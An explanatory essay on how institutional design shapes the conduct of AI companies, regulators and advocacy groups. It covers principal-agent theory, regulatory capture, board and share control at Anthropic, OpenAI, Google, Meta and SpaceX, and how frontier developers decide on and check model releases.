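# How institutional design shapes the conduct of AI companies, regulators and advocacy groups

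## Why an organisation's structure affects its conduct

Institutional design means an organisation's lasting arrangements for appointing and removing leaders, raising money, hiring and paying staff, dividing decision-making authority, and dealing with people who object. Economists and political scientists have studied these arrangements for decades in firms, central banks and government agencies. They matter in artificial intelligence because a handful of companies train the most capable models, and those companies' own employees do much of the work of judging whether the models are safe.

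Those companies are called frontier developers. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust may appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Google builds its Gemini models inside a much larger search and advertising business. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is controlled by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares carry extra votes. SpaceX, the rocket company, bought Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026. Musk was expected to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after its stock offering, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*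 (2026). The AI unit is now called SpaceXAI, as *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported in July.

Public bodies oversee or test what the companies make. The American testing centre, CAISSI, is part of the standards agency NIST and evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside the British government, on a budget about eight times the American centre's $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces European rules on general-purpose models. American states are also involved. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI before it restructured in 2025.

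Civil society groups cannot compel anyone to act, so they campaign and monitor companies and public bodies. Not For Private Gain, a coalition, published five indicators for judging whether OpenAI takes its new structure seriously. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, follows bodies such as the American testing centre, and MacKenzie covered the centre's 2025 renaming for the group.

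### Principals, agents and conflicts of interest

A principal is someone who depends on another person, the agent, to act on her behalf. The principal-agent problem arises when the agent wants something a little different from what the principal wants and knows things she does not. A car owner faces this problem when she asks a mechanic what needs repairing, since the mechanic knows more about the brakes and earns more from a longer list of repairs. Organisations contain chains of these relationships. Shareholders rely on a board, the board on a chief executive, and the chief executive on the heads of divisions. A legislature relies on a regulator in much the same way.

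Principals can respond by monitoring their agents. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on the design of government agencies, describes two ways in which politicians do this. In "police-patrol" oversight, politicians inspect the agency themselves through hearings and budget reviews. In "fire-alarm" oversight, which they tend to prefer, they create procedures that let affected people alert them to problems, such as the American requirement that agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and respond to them.

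A conflict of interest exists when someone whose duty is to judge impartially also has a stake in the answer, whether or not the person gives in to it. Even an honest judge steps aside from her brother's trial, because neither she nor anyone else could be sure how the relationship had affected her judgement. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed to a conflict built into OpenAI's rules at the time. The chief executive appointed the internal group that reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the board depended on that group for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

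### Formal and effective power

OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. A body's formal power, which is what it may do on paper, can differ from its effective power, which is what it can do in practice given its information, staff, allies and fear of the consequences.

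Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a mathematical model of how the two come apart when information is the scarce thing. A superior and a subordinate must settle on one project out of several that look alike at first, some of which would be bad mistakes. Both spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his favourite, and she accepts it, because choosing blind could go much worse. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

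*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort.

The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a board informs itself on one matter in five, and its managers on nine in ten. The managers then decide 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and the board 20%, even though the board has the right to overrule the managers on every matter. In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough to act. Overload and urgency leave the superior less time to learn, so the subordinate makes more of the decisions. Splitting the right to intervene among several superiors has the same effect.

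In the model, a superior who investigates more ends up with subordinates who investigate less. A subordinate benefits from his research mainly when the superior is uninformed. An extra unit of *e* earns him (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is the value of his favourite project to him, and that return shrinks as *E* grows. Rubber-stamping makes sense only while the two sides' interests roughly agree. A board that thought its managers' aims directly opposed its own would do better to refuse any proposal it could not check.

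The model leaves out allies and fear, which strongly influenced events at OpenAI in 2023. Research on central banks captures some of their effect. Carrigan and Poole report that the economist Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that, in developing countries, the turnover of central bank heads was a better guide to a bank's independence than any provision in its statute. Independence here means being able to reach and act on an unwelcome conclusion without losing one's job, money or access.

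### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that this must happen consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The fact that an industry benefits from a regulation is therefore not enough, by itself, to count as capture.

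In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the country's railway regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost in name only. Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

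They ask anyone who alleges capture to show the following:

- an account of the public interest that opponents could, in principle, show to be wrong
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the first of these, the public interest, can be read from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Most accusations fall short on the third, showing that the industry caused the shift. Almost any regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. This is a problem for the approach of the economist George Stigler, who thought one could deduce a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. His 1971 article founded much of the modern theory. Even in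 the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished American airline regulator, which Carpenter and Moss consider the closest to proven, there is no firm evidence that the airlines' own efforts caused the shift.

Capture also comes in degrees. The public still gains from a weakly captured regulation, though less than it should, but would be better off if the government scrapped a strongly captured one or started again. Early theorists worried mostly about firms that used regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common complaint in recent decades concerns "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. In "cultural" capture, officials come to see problems as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss hold claims of cultural capture to the same standard of proof, and concede that such a strict test may miss some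 real cases.

A licensing law for AI could protect the largest developers from new competitors, and a voluntary testing scheme could become a formality. Carrigan and Poole note that an agency's distance from politicians can expose it to industry influence, but can also protect it when the industry has won over the politicians.

### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

Most of what matters about a safety post, a board or an agency comes out in the answers to five questions:

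1. Who appoints and removes the people in it?
2. Who pays?
3. Who holds the information?
4. Who can stop a decision?
5. What happens to someone who objects?

A hypothetical safety reviewer at an AI company tests a new model, finds that it gives real help with breaking into computer networks, and wants three more weeks to see how bad the problem is. Her manager earns a large bonus if the model launches on the first of the month.

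An employee who reviews an AI product before release might work for a manager who hired her, writes her appraisal, pays her salary from the team's budget and can move her to another team. She has the test results, but the executives read only the manager's one-page summary. She can recommend a delay, but only the head of product, who has seen the summary, can order one. If she insists, she keeps her job but gets a reputation for being difficult, and the next review goes to a colleague.

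This can happen without anyone lying. The manager may sincerely think three weeks is excessive, and the bonus makes that easy to believe. Partial fixes may not help much. If the company gives the reviewer a veto but the manager still appraises her, she would be unwise to use it. If the company lets her send the full results to a board committee, the committee learns about the problem, but she may still suffer for reporting it. And a reviewer whom nobody could remove or overrule might delay harmless products for months without facing any consequences, which is the same principal-agent problem with the reviewer as the agent.

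### Character, competition and law

Someone could accept all of this and still think structure is secondary. A manager of good character would have passed on the full results regardless of the bonus, and a determined bad manager can get round most procedures. Even Carrigan and Poole, whose subject is structure, conclude that it does not fully determine how a regulator performs and that "management still matters."

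Another version of the objection is that competition limits what internal oversight can achieve. If a rival will release a similar model next week, even a highly independent reviewer may decide only which company releases first. Investors also apply pressure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's share offering to put growing pressure on its unusual governance. Others hold that only law can constrain companies, because a company can rewrite its own arrangements but not a statute. Caputo partly agrees, arguing for stronger safety bodies inside the companies while holding that some outside regulation would still be necessary.

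An organisation's structure may be a result of its leaders' priorities rather than a cause of its conduct. Leaders who already care about safety are more likely to set up a strong safety committee, which may then get the credit for what they would have done anyway. Something similar happened with central banks. Economists broadly agree that countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation. But Carrigan and Poole cite work by Daunfeldt and De Luna showing that in the rich countries of the OECD low inflation often came before legal independence, and work by Adam Posen tracing actual independence to the financial sector's opposition to inflation.

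The case for structure is that it remains when people leave and governs who replaces them. Anthropic's founders seem to recognise this, judging by KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which discusses the company's plan for control long after its present leaders depart. The disagreement over whether character or structure counts is partly testable. When leaders change but the rules stay the same, conduct should change if character is what counts, whereas much of it should continue if structure is.

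### What counts as evidence

The most convincing test would be a randomised experiment. A government could randomly assign factory inspectors to be paid either from a central fund or by the factories they inspect, and then compare their reports. Since the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their reports too large to be chance would come from how they were paid.

Comparisons across many organisations are the next best evidence. Mattia Guidi's study of competition authorities in the European Union, for instance, found that the more independent ones investigated and punished more cases. But countries willing to make an authority independent may differ in other ways that also encourage enforcement. Careful researchers try to measure those differences, but they can never be certain they have found them all.

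A single case can show in detail how something happened. It can also disprove a general claim, as the events of November 2023 disproved the claim that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can always make the dismissal last. But one case can't show how often such a thing happens, or what would have happened if the same people had worked within a different structure.

The evidence from AI so far consists mostly of single cases. No company chooses its board at random, and the few frontier developers differ in leadership, size and line of business as well as in structure, so the effect of, say, a trust is very hard to isolate. The arrangements are also new. OpenAI's dates from October 2025, and the American testing centre has had three names since the start of that year. Central banks can be judged by inflation, but AI companies have no equivalent measure, since a careless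 one might go years without a serious accident. Much of the record is also private, and ABC News reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its research.

The evidence could remain weak even with a longer history. Regulatory agencies have existed for more than a century, yet Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* still calls weak evidence an "open secret" of research on capture. For AI, the better evidence has to come from older industries, and it applies only where the same mechanism is at work. An experiment on factory inspectors, for example, is informative about the people who test AI models if those testers also rely on the company they assess to hire them again.

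## Who controls the board of an AI company

In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX all differ from this. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body meant to look after the public's interests chooses most or all of the directors. At the other three, founders hold shares with extra votes.

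### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than shareholders' interests. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

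In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to illustrate what public benefit corporation status can change. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than the price.

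The duty is loose, though. The law does not fix how much weight each interest gets, and there is no agreed way to measure benefit to humanity. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how the board balances these interests, so other people whom the company affects cannot enforce the duty. A board could accept or reject a lucrative contract and defend either choice as reasonable. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". There is little precedent, since the listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

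With this much discretion, a lot depends on who the directors are, and public benefit status does not settle who chooses them.

### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of share

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argued that trustees with no financial interest in the company would be independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The trust's power grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus.

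The offering in November 2026 added a special share for the founders. Anthropic now has five classes of share, and they separate votes from profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9%, at one vote per share | Yes |
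| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Two of the largest outside investors therefore have no general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before a slight dilution from extra shares sold in the offering. If either sold to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9%. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that new Class A shares don't dilute the founders' majority either.

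The trust has seats for five trustees. The trustees choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026. One seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus, so three of the four trustees would have to agree on any appointment.

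The founders have some part in this process. They helped to select the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker. The trustees must also give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of new appointments. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so the founders have a chance to object, though not a veto. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on the committee, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

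Anthropic kept other terms secret for years. As of early October 2026, it had published neither the trust agreement nor a "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently joined, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). The Voting Agreement might have obliged the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The prospectus has since disclosed how the trustees are chosen, but readers would also need the agreements to know whether the trustees are free to choose any director they like.

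### What each party can do alone

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors and decides shareholder resolutions. Outside shareholders therefore cannot pass a resolution or elect a director without the founders' support. Before the offering, outside shareholders had slightly more power because holders of preferred shares, a class for investors, filled one board seat. The founders' votes now decide who fills that seat.

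Any Class A shares the founders control add to their majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes shares belonging to two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

However, four of the seven founders must agree to direct the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so outside shareholders decide the outcome. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three against three on a resolution that 60% of Class A votes support, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the resolution passes.

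The trust has no general vote, but its four directors can outvote the other three on anything that needs a simple majority of the board, including dismissing the chief executive. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That seems right mainly in an indirect sense, because under the terms of the offering the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and influence both through advice and the directors they pick. The charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to warn the trust before some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would have given the trust's directors time to oppose them.

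The trust's majority on the board is also narrow. Zinner notes that one of its four appointments needs additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats on its own. If the fourth stays empty, the board has six members, and a disagreement between the trust's directors and the others ends in a 3–3 tie.

Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had still not named a replacement in early October. The vacancy left the trust's directors with three of the six votes, one short of a majority. A tied motion normally fails, but under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months, he could therefore have prevailed over all the trust's directors on an ordinary business question. He would presumably have had a conflict on a motion to dismiss him, but three votes would not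 have been enough to pass it. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

### Who can change or abolish the trust

Stokel-Walker writes that any change to Anthropic's structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he also expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through their special share. Employees' Class E shares carry votes on a few protected subjects. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to use the shares as tie-breakers.

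The charter in force before the offering gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting its Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops inferred from this that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and presumed that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders held that power.

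Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, so that about a third of the seats come up for election each year, according to KSL. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect all their directors every year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If the Class T stock ever passed to someone who did not share the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

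### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit's board controlled the business and the directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. A majority of the directors voted that month to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's directors lacked the support of the people who made the company valuable. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. If they had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of an organisation with almost no staff. The directors gave way within days, and Altman returned.

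In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board loses effective power when its managers know more than it does. In this case the directors were willing to overrule management, but they lost because the staff could quit. Better-informed directors would have faced the same threat, although a fuller explanation of the dismissal might have persuaded some employees to stay.

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, but that people still dispute exactly what happened. The review deserves some weight but not complete confidence, because the new board commissioned it from the law firm WilmerHale and OpenAI published only a summary. If the finding is correct, the crisis did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous project. However, a board that dismissed a popular chief executive over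 safety could still face the same threat from its employees.

### OpenAI since its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation chooses the whole board, though it owns only 26% of the equity. The holders of the other 74% could outvote it if votes followed ownership, but they cannot install a director of their own.

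This power is broader than that of Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it controls, which the trust was designed not to have. Its 26% stake could fund a great deal of charitable work, but it also gives the Foundation's directors a reason to want OpenAI to grow.

A memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirms the Foundation's right to choose the company's directors. This was one of the conditions on which the attorney general did not object to the restructuring. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, considers these protections stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over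 the business. She also warns that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed, because the company has to publish so little.

The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is a weaker check when the same people sit on both boards. Nearly every Foundation director is also a director of the company, according to Fortune (2026). If the Foundation's board had nine members and seven of them were also company directors, only two would have no seat on the company's board. A majority takes five votes, so at least three people would have to vote against themselves or their fellow company directors to remove the company's directors.

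OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The Foundation therefore has at least two directors who can judge the company's board from outside it. They can raise concerns, but they could not remove anyone without support from directors who serve on both boards.

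Fried, a critic of the arrangement whom Fortune interviewed, argues that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, and that Altman selected the current board. He doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy" soon. He worries about the coming decades, when less congenial people may hold the same seats. He compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which got an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. That board later fought its parent company in court.

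### Founder control at Meta, SpaceX and Google

Musk is expected to hold enough votes at SpaceX to outvote all other shareholders combined by more than four to one, so a board that dismissed him could expect him to replace it. Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each, while other shareholders have one vote per share or none. Control can pass gradually to ordinary shareholders as the founders sell or give away their stock.

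Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's share structure borrows from Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. But Anthropic's seven founders share their voting majority, and it lets them fill only three board seats. If the directors appointed by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not use the general vote to remove those directors, whereas Musk could do so at SpaceX.

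None of the three founder-controlled companies has a separate body with the power to hold its founder to a public mission. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but ABC News points out that the words were not legally binding. Founder control does at least make it clear who is responsible. At Meta or SpaceX the same person has both the formal and the effective power to decide, so a crisis like OpenAI's is much less likely, and so is any successful challenge to a founder's judgement.

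### Do these structures protect a mission?

The argument for supervoting shares is that investors who can replace the board will eventually use that power to demand profits, so a company that wants to give up revenue for safety needs someone who can refuse them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the founders each own a roughly equal and fairly modest stake, so without the extra votes they would have had only a limited say once the public bought shares. The company's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The trust is supposed to continue that mission after they leave.

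Critics reply that the votes which protect Anthropic's founders also prevent ordinary shareholders from replacing them if their judgement turns out to be poor. The trustees choose their own successors, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls selecting five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Investors knew the terms when they bought their shares, but the public, in whose name the company justifies the arrangement, has no vote.

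Anthropic's defenders can answer that the founders do not control the board, since the trust elects the majority and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This does distinguish Anthropic from Meta and SpaceX. The difference matters less if, as Mowshowitz believes, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, because staff may well side with the leaders they work for. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could influence the outcome only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees can make the same threat but also have some formal votes, and many own stock whose value depends on the company's success.

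Other sceptics doubt that the trust could resist investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch from before the 2026 charter, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It also argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The new share classes partly answer this objection, because Amazon and Google have no general vote and other outside shareholders cannot win a vote against the founders.

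Investors can apply pressure without votes, however. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also sell it chips or computing capacity, and their contracts govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to influence the company. But the rights could make a costly decision harder, and the contracts would still bind the company no matter who held a majority on the board.

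The evidence so far suggests that special voting rights protect these companies well against outside shareholders who want to replace the directors. They offer less protection against a management backed by the staff and the main funders. OpenAI's directors had all the votes they needed in 2023 but still failed. To succeed in a similar conflict, a trust or foundation would need directors willing to oppose the chief executive, a credible successor, and enough support among employees to keep the company running afterward.

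## Who decides whether a model is released, and who checks the decision

Boards rarely decide whether to release individual models. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, with advice from the people who assess the model's dangers. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's published safety framework, sets out this procedure, along with rules for testing models and for what the company will do when risks pass set thresholds. The rules cover abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

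### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

If a new OpenAI model seems unusually good at biology, for example, staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company.

The Group judges whether the model has reached a threshold. In biology, "High" means the model gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. "Critical" means, among other things, that the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. If the automated tests are inconclusive, the Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

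If the Group settles on High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release, so staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. The report covers how the harm could come about, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and how much risk is left. The Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

The chief executive or his designee then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. He does not have to follow the Group's recommendation or even wait for it, and OpenAI states that the Group has no power to "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the Group's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who often recommended delaying launches would depend on those same leaders for reappointment.

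OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee announced in May 2024, sits above the chief executive, according to OpenAI (2025). Under the 2025 framework, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets all the company's own safety thresholds.

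The committee therefore has a veto, but the published procedure does not require its approval before a release. It has to learn of a problem in time to use the veto, and much of what it knows comes from the executives it oversees. Under these conditions, Aghion and Tirole's model would predict that the executives make most of the real decisions.

Written records may make the decision easier to check. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could undermine that reasoning. The company also keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's own conclusions. A committee member who asked for both records could see where the chief executive had departed from the Group's advice. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the Group's recommendation,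 with some limits for sensitive material.

The Group also reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive or his designee decides on them, as with releases. An existing rule lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

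### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model, after reading reports on its capabilities and safeguards. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer had more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, because he was one of the two decision-makers. But both holders of the post up to then, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders with a stake in the company's success.

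Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its share prospectus did not settle whether management must defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that it do so.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives the decision to committees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the argument adequate before general release. Google lists several councils that could do this but does not name an executive who makes the final decision.

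| | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Staff who write the safety case |
| Decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance council |
| Can stop it | Safety and Security Committee; full board | Either of the two deciders, by withholding agreement | The council, by rejecting the safety case |
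| Informed | Employees, on request | Board and trust, before release | Governments, in some serious cases |

Under the policy's procedure, Anthropic's board only received information, but it could stop a release by instructing or replacing the chief executive.

### Why NASA separated technical authority from the schedule

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is responsible for the company's growth and also decides, alone or with one colleague, how much risk to accept. NASA's space shuttle programme had a similar arrangement in 2003.

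In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisation was as much a cause of the accident as the foam strike. The managers responsible for the programme's cost and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. The shuttle was not designed to withstand foam strikes, yet flights continued after many of them. Managers were working towards a February 2004 launch date for a section of the International Space Station. Safety staff relied on the programme for funding.

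The investigators wanted a separate technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that had no responsibility for schedule or cost. It alone would grant waivers, and it would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to fly. Even a conscientious manager can give too much weight to a month's delay, because the manager knows exactly what it will cost, whereas the danger from a piece of foam is uncertain and may come to nothing.

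NASA set up an engineering and safety centre that could do its own analysis, and gave authority over technical requirements to its chief engineer. It later divided that authority among engineering, safety and medical officials who did not report to programme managers. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because they feared that more foam could break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

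The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since earlier shuttles had also survived foam strikes. But the objection reached the top of the agency, as the engineers' concerns in 2003 had not, and Griffin had to take responsibility for overruling it.

An AI company could copy this by giving one official, outside the product teams and with a separate budget, sole power to grant exceptions to its safety thresholds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the expertise for this, but it can only advise. One difficulty is that AI thresholds contain words such as "meaningful", which leave more room for argument about whether anyone has broken a rule than NASA's written requirement that foam must not hit the shuttle.

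### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and many other large companies divide the control of risk into three "lines". The first is the people who run the work, such as a bank's traders. The second, the risk department, sets limits on the risks they take and monitors those risks. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. If traders keep exceeding their limits and the risk department keeps excusing them, the auditors should notice and tell the board.

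At an AI company, the researchers and product teams would be the first line, and the staff who set thresholds and assess dangerous capabilities would be the second. The status of OpenAI's second line is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintained that the team remained. OpenAI's two frameworks provide for security audits and for legal and compliance reviews, but they describe no internal audit unit that would serve as the third line by examining release decisions and reporting to the board.

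Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out what such a unit could examine:

- **The model:** whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether its filters reliably block harmful answers.
- **The systems around it:** who can use unreleased models, how well the company protects them from theft, and whether monitoring would catch abuse.
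- **Governance:** who holds decision rights, how problems reach the board, and what happens when someone overrides a safety control.

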